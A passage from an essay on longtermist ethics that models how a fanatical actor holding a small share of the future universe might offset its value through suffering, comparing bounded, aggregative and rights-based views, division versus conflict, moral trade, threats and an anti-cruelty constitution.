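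A defender of symmetry could also distinguish between outweighing an atrocity and justifying it. A future with a trillion happy galaxies and one hell may be better than no future at all, but the same galaxies without the hell would be better still. Even a classical utilitarian would therefore condemn the hell unless it was the only way to get the galaxies. The case is difficult when the galaxies are impossible without the hell, for instance if refusing a fanatical actor its share would start a war that destroyed civilisation. Classical utilitarians would then accept the hell if there was enough flourishing elsewhere, and Vinding asks whether they should.

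### Whether value keeps growing

The formula F – wS assumes that twice as many happy galaxies are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views with this assumption linear and unbounded. These views imply that we should accept gambles that decision theorists call fanatical. They rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of a wonderful society confined to our solar system.

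Bounded views avoid this by putting a ceiling on value, so that each extra happy galaxy adds less than the one before. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe may be infinite and contain countless other civilisations, so humanity would change the total only slightly, and over such a small change any smooth value curve is almost straight. The ceiling matters only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out a serious flaw in views that limit value in this second way. They can rank one option above another even though the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some.

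A bounded view also has to combine goods and bads in some order. With joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the result. With separate aggregation, we apply a limit to the goods and another to the bads, and only then combine them. Suppose one unit of good achieves half the possible value, two achieve three-quarters, three achieve seven-eighths, and so on, and that bads work the same way in the other direction. Compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and no bads:

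- Joint aggregation gives the mixed outcome 0.998 and the pure one 0.969, so it prefers the mixed one.
- Separate aggregation gives the mixed outcome 0.999 – 0.5 = 0.499 and the pure one 0.969, so it strongly prefers the pure one.

The gap becomes enormous at cosmic scale. The table uses Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 10^22 stars and counts each star as one unit, with a = 1 and w = 1. It assumes that every star outside the region of suffering is flourishing. A value of 1 is the best possible future, and 0 is as good as extinction. In the last row, each star of suffering subtracts 0.5, with no limit on the total.

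| View | One star of suffering | 1% of stars in suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and unbounded | almost 1 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling, joint aggregation | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Ceiling and floor, separate aggregation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate aggregation | 0.5 | –5 × 10^19 |

One star in 10^22 is a very strict standard. The same share of today's global wealth (about $400 trillion) would be a few millionths of a cent.

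Under joint aggregation, a fanatical actor could fill 49% of the stars with suffering and the future would still count as almost perfect, because the surplus of good stars would still be far more than is needed to reach the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a "scale tipping" problem, in which a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel some larger number of happy galaxies. Adding one pleasant society around a single star then changes the future from as bad as extinction to mostly great.

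The problem with a floor on suffering is that a fanatic who expanded from ten stars to 10^20 would make the future hardly any worse, because the bads in this example almost reach their limit after about ten stars. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected limits of this kind, writing in a passage Vinding quotes that the badness of extra suffering "never declines", however many others are already suffering.

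Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation without a floor perhaps the least implausible bounded view. It resembles a lexical view without the sharp borderline, because flourishing can never be worth more than 1, and more than two stars of suffering outweigh that. But with the numbers in the table, a one in 10^19 chance of the 1% hell would make extinction preferable to an otherwise perfect future. Anyone who holds this view has to either accept that or explain why tiny chances should count for less.

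### Views that do not add up welfare

Someone who believes in rights may refuse to weigh one person's suffering against other people's flourishing at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that using a person for others' benefit ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has". *The Separateness of Persons Objection* gives the utilitarian reply that everyone who would benefit also has only one life, and that nobody can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against them. That is a fair answer to people who object to paying taxes, but a veto over one's own torture is a much narrower demand, and it is harder to see why that would be unreasonable.

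In a divided universe, the fanatical actor clearly violates its victims' rights, but it is less clear whether the other actors do. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. The flourishing galaxies wouldn't depend on the fanatic's victims in this way, so their inhabitants wouldn't be using anyone. But if they had signed an agreement that gave the fanatic its share, knowing what it planned, they would be partly responsible for the victims' suffering.

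Philosophers who refuse to add up harms, as Taurek did, can instead compare individual complaints and try to make the strongest one as weak as possible. On the strictest version of this view, the number of victims makes no difference, so a universe with one victim in agony for a million years is as bad as one with 10^41 such victims. Reducing a fanatic's share from 1% to a millionth would then achieve nothing, which is hard to believe. Letting numbers decide between equally strong complaints would avoid this conclusion.

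*Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster* argues against the middle position, on which only harms of similar severity add up, using examples such as factory farming. If each animal lived briefly enough, its complaint could be weaker than one person's interest in eating meat, and then no number of animals would count against the farm. A fanatic could likewise weaken each complaint by splitting a million years of agony among trillions of digital minds that each lasted one second.

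The simplest position is that a universe containing a hell is unacceptable, however small the hell and whatever else exists. Many people share this view, and adding more happy galaxies doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't help us choose when every option contains a hell. If the only alternative to a small hell is a war that would produce a larger one, both outcomes are unacceptable, and the position gives no reason to prefer the one with fewer victims.

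### Averaging over moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. An obvious response is to average w across them, giving each view as much weight as we think it is likely to be correct. Suppose someone is 90% confident that w = 1, 9% confident that w = 10, and 1% confident that w = 1,000,000. The average is

0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000.

More than 99.9% of the average comes from a view this person almost entirely rejects. Any confidence at all in a lexical view would make the average infinite.

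This method assumes that all the views agree about the value of flourishing and disagree only about suffering, but we could equally assume that they agree about suffering. Someone with w = 1,000,000 would then value a unit of flourishing only a millionth as much as a classical utilitarian does. The average value of flourishing becomes 0.9 + 0.009 + 0.00000001, or about 0.91, and the effective w is 1.1. The same beliefs give a weight of 10,000 under the first assumption and 1.1 under the second, just as averaging the cost ratio gave opposite answers depending on which side we held fixed.

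Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem when they average over three utilitarian views with equal confidence in each. If extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1 on all three views, the worst possible future is worth –1 on two of them and –10,000 on the third. Its average value is about –3,300, which comes almost entirely from the third view. They then compare a cautious plan, which will probably lead to a good but modest future, with an ambitious plan that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Averaged this way, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If we instead rescale the views so that each has about the same amount at stake overall, the two plans have nearly equal value.

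Their third method compares the views in pairs. They find it plausible that classical utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians agree about how bad suffering is but disagree about whether happiness has any value. That favours holding the badness of suffering fixed across the two views, which makes the ambitious plan look much better than the cautious one. But a lexical utilitarian might reply that classical utilitarians underestimate how bad agony is rather than overestimate the value of happiness, and no neutral scale exists to settle which description is right.

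In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill weights bads such as suffering around 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods. Vinding criticises an earlier analysis by Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves for leaving out views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically. Including those views could change the analysis's conclusion that creating a moderately happy life is a benefit. The choice of views can therefore matter as much as the method of combining them.

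The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests using a "moral parliament" instead of averaging moral views. Each view gets seats in proportion to our confidence in it, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do, so the method doesn't need a common scale of value. Delegates for a lexical view with 1% of the seats couldn't dictate every decision, but they could trade their votes on nearly everything else for a ban on torture, which most of the other delegates would happily support anyway.

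## The expected value of dividing the future among rival actors

To judge a future that a fanatical actor shares with everyone else, we have to subtract the suffering in its part from the flourishing in the rest. The result depends on the actor's share (f), the fraction of that share it uses to create suffering (d), the cost ratio (a), the moral weight of suffering (w) and achieved flourishing (g). Achieved flourishing is the flourishing the other actors produce per unit of resources, as a fraction of the most they could produce.

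### The value formula and the break-even share

Let 1 be the value of the best possible future, in which everyone uses the whole affectable universe as well as they can, and let 0 be the value of an empty universe. The other actors hold 1 – f of the resources, so they contribute (1 – f)g. The fanatical actor spends f × d of all resources on suffering. Each unit it spends produces a times as much suffering as it could have produced flourishing, and each unit of suffering counts w times. The value of the future is therefore

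V = (1 – f)g – f·d·a·w.

V falls as f grows, and it reaches zero when (1 – f)g equals f·d·a·w. Solving for f gives the break-even share:

f = g ÷ (g + d·a·w).

If the fanatical actor holds more than this, the future is worse than an empty universe.

The formula leaves out any flourishing inside the fanatical actor's share, such as the happy lives of its followers. It also assumes that the other actors cause no suffering. If they do, for instance by running sentient programs as labour, we should weight that suffering and subtract it from g. A negative g would make the future worse than nothing even without the fanatical actor.

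The table covers four cases. The first two columns of results assume that the actor uses its whole share to create suffering, and the last assumes that it uses a thousandth of it.

| Case | Break-even share, d = 1 | V with a 1% share, d = 1 | Break-even share, d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other terms equal 1 | 50% | 0.98 | 99.9% |
| a·w = 100 | 1% | –0.01 | 91% |
| g = 0.05 | 5% | 0.04 | 98% |
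| a·w = 100 and g = 0.05 | 0.05% | –0.95 | 33% |

In the first case, a 1% share hardly matters, because it removes 0.01 of flourishing and adds 0.01 of suffering. In the second case, the same 1% cancels everything the other actors achieve. This case could arise if suffering took a tenth of the resources that flourishing does and counted ten times as much. In the last case, the future is nearly as bad as the best possible future is good. But if the actor spends only a thousandth of its share on suffering, it would need a third of the universe to cancel the rest, even on the least favourable assumptions in the table. People who disagree about whether a small fanatical share would ruin the future may therefore disagree about the actor's motives as much as about ethics.

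Because V is proportional to f, a 5% chance of a 1% share counts the same as a certain share of 0.05%. With d = 1, that is the break-even share in the last row. If only one in ten such actors would devote its share to suffering, the average d is 0.1, the break-even share rises to 0.5%, and the expected value is about 0.045. This assumes that the factors vary independently, which they may not.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik warns that his rough estimate follows one narrow branch of possible futures, and that most of the effect of promoting compromise probably lies in branches he ignores. The formula for V also leaves out a great deal, so it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how good the future will be.

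### How low achieved flourishing might be

The closest published number to a g of 0.05 is a guess by Will MacAskill, who puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at something like 5–10% of that of the best feasible future. He previously thought it was below 1%. Forethought reports that arguments about trade and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis then lowered it slightly.

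MacAskill's guess averages over many kinds of future, including some in which a few people hold all the power, and it excludes s-risks, so it isn't an estimate of g. It only illustrates that g could be low even if nobody wants anything bad to happen.

A low g is also compatible with a good future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that a world could be wildly better than ours and still achieve a tiny fraction of what is possible. He adds that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely or unimportant. Once we include negative futures, though, a low g makes V easy to cancel. If g were 0.00001 and the other terms were 1, a society could be delightful by our standards, but a fanatical actor with one part in 100,000 of the universe would cancel its value.

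We also have to measure g and a against the same best use of resources. In the earlier example, hedonium produces 1,000 units of flourishing per joule, human-like lives produce 1, and human-like victims produce 10 units of suffering. If the other actors choose human-like lives, then g = 0.001 and a = 0.01 when we treat hedonium as the best use, and g = 1 and a = 10 when we treat human-like lives as the best use. Either way g ÷ a is 0.1, and with d and w at 1 the break-even share is 9%. Combining g = 0.001 from the first comparison with a = 10 from the second would give 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of about 900. The last row of the table is valid only if its two assumptions describe separate problems.

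### Sharing the universe or fighting over it

Suppose the alternative to giving the fanatical actor 1% is a contest for everything, which it wins 1% of the time. If the others win, the future is worth g. If the fanatical actor wins, it is worth –d·a·w. The expected value of the contest is

0.99g – 0.01·d·a·w,

which is the same as the value of the division. The expected number of victims is also the same. In the starting case, the division produces about 10^41 digital victims for certain, and the contest has a 1% chance of producing 10^43.

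The two options are equal only if value is linear in resources, so that a hell a hundred times as large is a hundred times as bad. They can differ if value has limits. The next table uses the earlier example in which goods and bads almost reach their limits after about ten stars, with 10^22 stars in all and d, a, w and g equal to 1.

| View | 1% share for certain | 1% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
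| Linear and unbounded | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling and floor, goods and bads capped together | almost 1 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling and floor, goods and bads capped separately | 0 | 0.98 |
| Ceiling but no floor, capped separately | –5 × 10^19 | –5 × 10^19 |

When we cap goods and bads separately, the division is certain to reach both limits. The flourishing is worth 1 and the terrible region is worth –1, so they cancel. In the contest, 99 outcomes in 100 contain no terrible region. Someone who thinks that any universe containing a hell is unacceptable might also prefer the contest, because it makes a hell rare instead of certain.

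The contest has an advantage only if there is a floor. With a floor, a hell that fills the universe is hardly worse than one that fills 1% of it, even though it has a hundred times as many victims. Anyone who most wants to avoid the worst outcome should prefer the division, because it limits the fanatical actor to 1%.

Real contests differ from this one in two ways. The fanatical actor's chance of winning, q, may not equal the share it would have accepted, and fighting does harm of its own, which we can call c. The contest is better on the linear view only if

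(f – q)(g + d·a·w) > c.

Suppose f is 1% and q is 0.5%. With the other terms at 1, the left side is 0.01, so a war with much more than a 1% chance of destroying civilisation would not be worth fighting. With a·w = 100, the left side is about 0.5, which seems to justify enormous risks, but a high a·w also makes suffering in the war count for more. If the two sides together used 0.5% of the universe's resources for torture or carrying out threats, that alone would cancel the gain.

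We also can't safely assume that q would be below f. Althaus and his co-authors point out that most fanatics who took power, including Lenin and Mao, did so through violent coups or revolutions. They also report a crude analysis in which more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during or as a direct result of great-power conflicts. A war against one fanatical actor could therefore create another, possibly on the winning side.

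### Why rivals might refuse to settle

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes two factions that both do better by compromising. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each has a 50% chance of winning a contest worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each has an expected value of 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and species variety. If the two sides agreed to let the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, each side might get 60 for certain.

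Tomasik cites a standard argument by the political scientist James Fearon that two states with perfect information should always prefer to negotiate and divide what they are fighting over roughly according to each side's chance of winning. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons to prefer settlement: open conflict destroys things, people dislike risk, and the two sides may produce or enjoy more together than apart.

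Fanatics are likely to misjudge their chances. When ISIS set out to create a caliphate in 2014, its budget may have been about $2 billion, and it faced a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. If an actor with a 1% chance of winning believes its chance is 30%, it will reject a 1% share of the universe, and the others will have to either fight it or offer it about 30%.

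Some aims are also hard to divide. The al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the holiest site in Judaism, and neither side would regard getting half of the site as half a success. A fanatic might feel the same about a universe that still contained heretics. Tomasik gives the more abstract example of an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. This agent would get a quarter of the maximum value from a guaranteed half of all matter, but half the maximum on average from a 50% chance of all matter, so it would rather gamble. He thinks such agents are rare but worth watching for.

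A settlement can fail even between actors that want one. Each side has to stay armed in case the other breaks the agreement, whereas the winner of a war can disarm. An actor that plans for billions of years might decide that one war would take fewer resources than permanent defence.

### Whether the share would last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. Defenders have lost such advantages before, when new weapons overcame castles and trenches. But no new weapon could surprise a civilisation that had already invented everything it ever would.

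Distance favours the defender in several ways. An invading ship has to slow down when it arrives, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out, and it can't count on finding equipment there to help it stop. So it has to carry braking fuel, and accelerating that fuel takes extra energy. A missile that crashes into its target doesn't need braking fuel.

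A laser gives no warning, because no sign of the attack can arrive before the beam does. But it would be a poor weapon between galaxies, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains. Someone in Andromeda who fires at the Milky Way sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to be hit after that long, but a habitat that changes course even slightly could be anywhere in an enormous volume.

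These arguments give less reason to think a fanatical actor would be safe if it needs large structures close to its stars. A swarm that runs 10^25 victims on one star's light has to stay near that star, and may be too big or too fragile to dodge an attack. Outsiders might be able to destroy it, but they would kill the victims as well. To free the victims, outsiders would have to send something that can slow down, land and fight, which is the hardest kind of attack.

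The actor would also have to keep control of its own territory. Forethought suggests that a ruler could do this in stages, with a government that is secure for 10 years using that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that any single actor could dominate space permanently, partly because power and data are hard to send over planetary distances and radiation constantly damages equipment. These problems seem more serious for a ruler who wants central control than for copies of a regime that govern themselves.

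Tomasik raises the stronger objection that minds complex enough to run a civilisation may not keep the same goals for billions of years. If the actor lost interest in cruelty after a tenth of the time that the universe can support minds, its average d would be a tenth as high.

But values can also drift in the other direction. Suppose that every million years, one in 10,000 non-fanatical regions becomes fanatical and one in 100 fanatical regions reforms. The fanatical share then settles at about 1%, whether it started at zero or at 50%. The original division, which is decisive only if values stay fixed, would hardly matter in that case, and lowering the rate at which regions become fanatical would achieve much more than negotiating a smaller share.

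Outsiders might not intervene even if they could. The United States stayed out of the Second World War until late 1941, and it later armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan because they were fighting the Soviet Union. A rival power might likewise protect a fanatical actor that was useful to it. But the other 99% would include many actors, and a rescue might need only one of them to care enough. Intervention would be easiest early on, before the fanatical actor has left the solar system and while its neighbours are still light-minutes or light-hours away.

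### Ways of dividing the universe

The size of the fanatical share could depend on the method of division, and Forethought considers three. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the groups that are most powerful when space settlement begins get nearly everything. If a government auctions star systems, nearly everything goes to the richest groups. A principled procedure could avoid both results, but people might choose the wrong principle.

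On present figures, the three clearly fanatical states would get about 0.5% of the universe in a division by GDP and about 2% in a division by population. Equal shares for each person would give fanatics worldwide about 6–12%. With a·w = 100 and d and g at 1, V is about 0.5 for a share of 0.5%, –1 for 2%, and –11 for 12%. On these extreme assumptions, giving each person an equal share seems the fairest procedure but produces the worst result. If d were 0.001 instead, V would be close to 0.9 or higher in every case.

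In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and then letting them trade. With 20 billion reachable galaxies, everyone would start with two. Althaus and his co-authors object that any system with such broad sovereignty gives fanatics unchecked power inside their own territory. They also say that MacAskill now seems more pessimistic about such proposals.

A second approach is to decide together how to use all the resources. Fanatics would probably be a minority and lose most votes, but they could trade their votes for harmful concessions. Requiring a large majority would make this harder, though it might let small groups veto things that nearly everyone else considers very good. Under ordinary majority rule, most people might ban something that a minority values enormously. MacAskill compares this to the way rich countries have criminalised psychedelic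 drugs, which some hedonists would count among the best goods available.

Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first probes leave, because negotiation becomes extremely slow afterwards. If representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years wide, met at its centre, each round would take 110 million years. They could hold about 10,000 rounds in a trillion years, or fewer given the expansion of space.

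The parties could agree on a single compromise and send it everywhere instead of giving each faction its own galaxies. Tomasik suggests this because nobody could then cheat by settling more than their part. It might also make cruelty easier to stop, because each galaxy would contain factions able to watch and restrain one another. If a fanatical actor had 1% of every galaxy instead of all of 200 million galaxies, its neighbours would be at most about 100,000 light years away in a galaxy the size of ours. But the fanatical actor would also have a base in every galaxy, and could win control of some of them.

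### Buying out cruelty

Moral trade is an exchange in which at least one party is trying to make the world better by its own standards. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. If Annie stops littering and Bob starts recycling, both think the world has improved. Trade works best when each party cares a lot about something the other can easily give up.

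Cruelty could be a good candidate for a trade. Suppose a·w = 100, the other terms are 1, and the fanatical actor has 1% of the universe, so V is –0.01. If the other actors double its share to 2% in return for an end to all cruelty, V rises to 0.98. They give up 1% of the universe and avoid suffering that counts as much as the best possible future.

Forethought is pessimistic about trade between groups that both value resources linearly, because each has one best use for every galaxy and rarely gains from a mixture. Trading to prevent cruelty is easier in one respect, because the other actors only need the fanatical actor to avoid one use of its resources, not to create what they value. It can still use those resources for other things, such as temples or monuments.

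The trade fails if the actor wants suffering more than anything else it could have. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom create beings that have both. The same resources can't satisfy both a side that wants its victims to suffer and a side that wants them not to. A simulated hell whose inmates felt nothing might satisfy an actor that cared about the spectacle, much as Tomasik thinks some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals. An actor that believed in real punishment would reject the simulation as fake.

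Sacred values are another obstacle, but Tomasik notes that people are more willing to give up one sacred value for another. A fanatical movement that would never sell its right to punish heretics might give it up if its enemies permanently recognised its holy places or stopped a practice it considered blasphemous. Negotiators would need to know what each movement holds sacred, and the other side would have to be willing to make the concession.

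Both sides must also trust the agreement. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make binding contracts possible, which would remove one of the main reasons such trades fail today. Checking compliance could still be difficult. Tomasik asks what would stop whoever controls a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors and sending back a false report.

### Executed threats

When other actors would gain from giving a cruel actor resources to stop, an actor can also gain by making threats. In the example, the others would benefit from ending the cruelty even if they had to give up nearly everything they owned, so an actor that knew this could demand far more than an extra 1%. An actor with no interest in suffering could also pretend to want it in order to be given resources to stop.

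Forethought claims that most of the value of the future could be lost even if only a small fraction of resources went into carrying out threats. In the formula, these resources have the same effect as a fanatical share of the same size with d = 1. If a·w is 100 and g is 1, using 0.5% of resources this way halves the value of the future, and using 1% reduces it to about zero. If g is 0.05, using 0.05% reduces it to about zero.

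The claim therefore depends on bads weighing much more than goods, either because suffering takes fewer resources to produce or because it counts for more. Forethought makes the same point and adds that if we cap goods and bads separately, both are likely to reach their limits, leaving the future worth nothing at best. If a·w is 1 and value is linear, using 1% of resources to carry out threats lowers V only to 0.98, so most of the value would disappear only if threats consumed a large part of the universe.

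Actors who are not fanatics might do this too. If everyone in the universe used a thousandth of their resources to carry out threats, V would fall by about 0.1 when a·w is 100.

Threats that succeed can also do damage. Forethought points out that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten anyone, and so could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people. That would lower g without anyone suffering. It concludes that preventing such threats would be worthwhile even if it took a lot of effort and resources.

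In work that Forethought cites, Tobias Baumann suggests that an actor could adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing suffering. An extortionist could then threaten to do the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. This could help against an extortionist that only wants a concession, but not against one that wants its victims to suffer. It also requires people to change their own motives in a way that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

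### What an anti-cruelty constraint is worth

Althaus and his co-authors propose an "intergalactic constitution" whose most important provision would be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They see it as an extension of current human rights law. The fanatical actor would keep its share and could use it for anything else.

The suffering at stake is f·d·a·w. If the rule has a probability p of preventing it, its expected benefit is p·f·d·a·w. Against this we have to set anything the other parties pay the actor to accept the rule, and the harm from any conflict over enforcement. If they give it an extra share s, and enforcement adds a probability r of a conflict that lowers the value of the future by L, the rule is worth

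p·f·d·a·w – s·g – r·L.

The table gives the expected benefit for a 1% share, assuming that the rule has an even chance of holding.

| Suffering fraction (d) | a·w | Suffering at stake | Expected benefit at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The benefit varies by a factor of 100,000, so the case for taking risks to enforce the rule varies just as much. In the second row, an added 1% chance of a war that destroyed civilisation would do about twice as much harm as the rule does good. In the last row, even a chance of one in 100,000 would be too high. In the first row, the rule would seem worth almost any risk, but only because the formula ranks a future without the rule below an empty universe, so anyone who rejects that ranking should also reject the risk.

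The loss to the party bound by the rule is harder to put in the formula. Most actors lose almost nothing, because they never intended to torture anyone. A fanatical actor loses something it may value more than all its other projects. This loss matters in practice because it affects how much the actor will demand in return and how hard it will resist, even though few people would count a frustrated wish to torture as a serious loss.

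It also affects p, because the actors most likely to obey the rule are the ones that would have caused no suffering anyway. If 99 actors out of 100 keep the rule and the hundredth is the only one that wanted to be cruel, the rule has achieved nothing. So p should be the chance that the rule restrains an actor that wants to break it, which is bound to be lower than the general rate of compliance.

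That chance is probably highest if the parties agree before anyone leaves the solar system. They could build the rule into the AI systems that travel with every probe, so enforcement wouldn't depend on messages or armies from other galaxies. This requires AI systems that keep their goals for billions of years, the ability Tomasik doubts. It also requires the fanatical actor to let others inspect its probes, and the actor might need only a small hidden launcher to escape.

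The parties would have to agree on what the rule covers. A fanatical actor might sign it and then insist that digital minds feel nothing, or that punishment for a crime is not cruelty. A broad definition would leave fewer loopholes but ban more things that other people value. Forethought also warns that committing to a few minimal moral norms could gradually lead to much broader control over what people may do. If that lowered g from 1 to 0.99, the loss would be about 0.01, more than the expected benefit in every row of the table except the first.

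Actors that expect to profit from threats have a reason to refuse such a rule. Althaus and his co-authors suggest making the protection mutual by also barring other people from gratuitously doing things that fanatics find intolerable, such as burning their holy books. This would take very few resources and would give sincere believers a reason to sign other than fear or payment.
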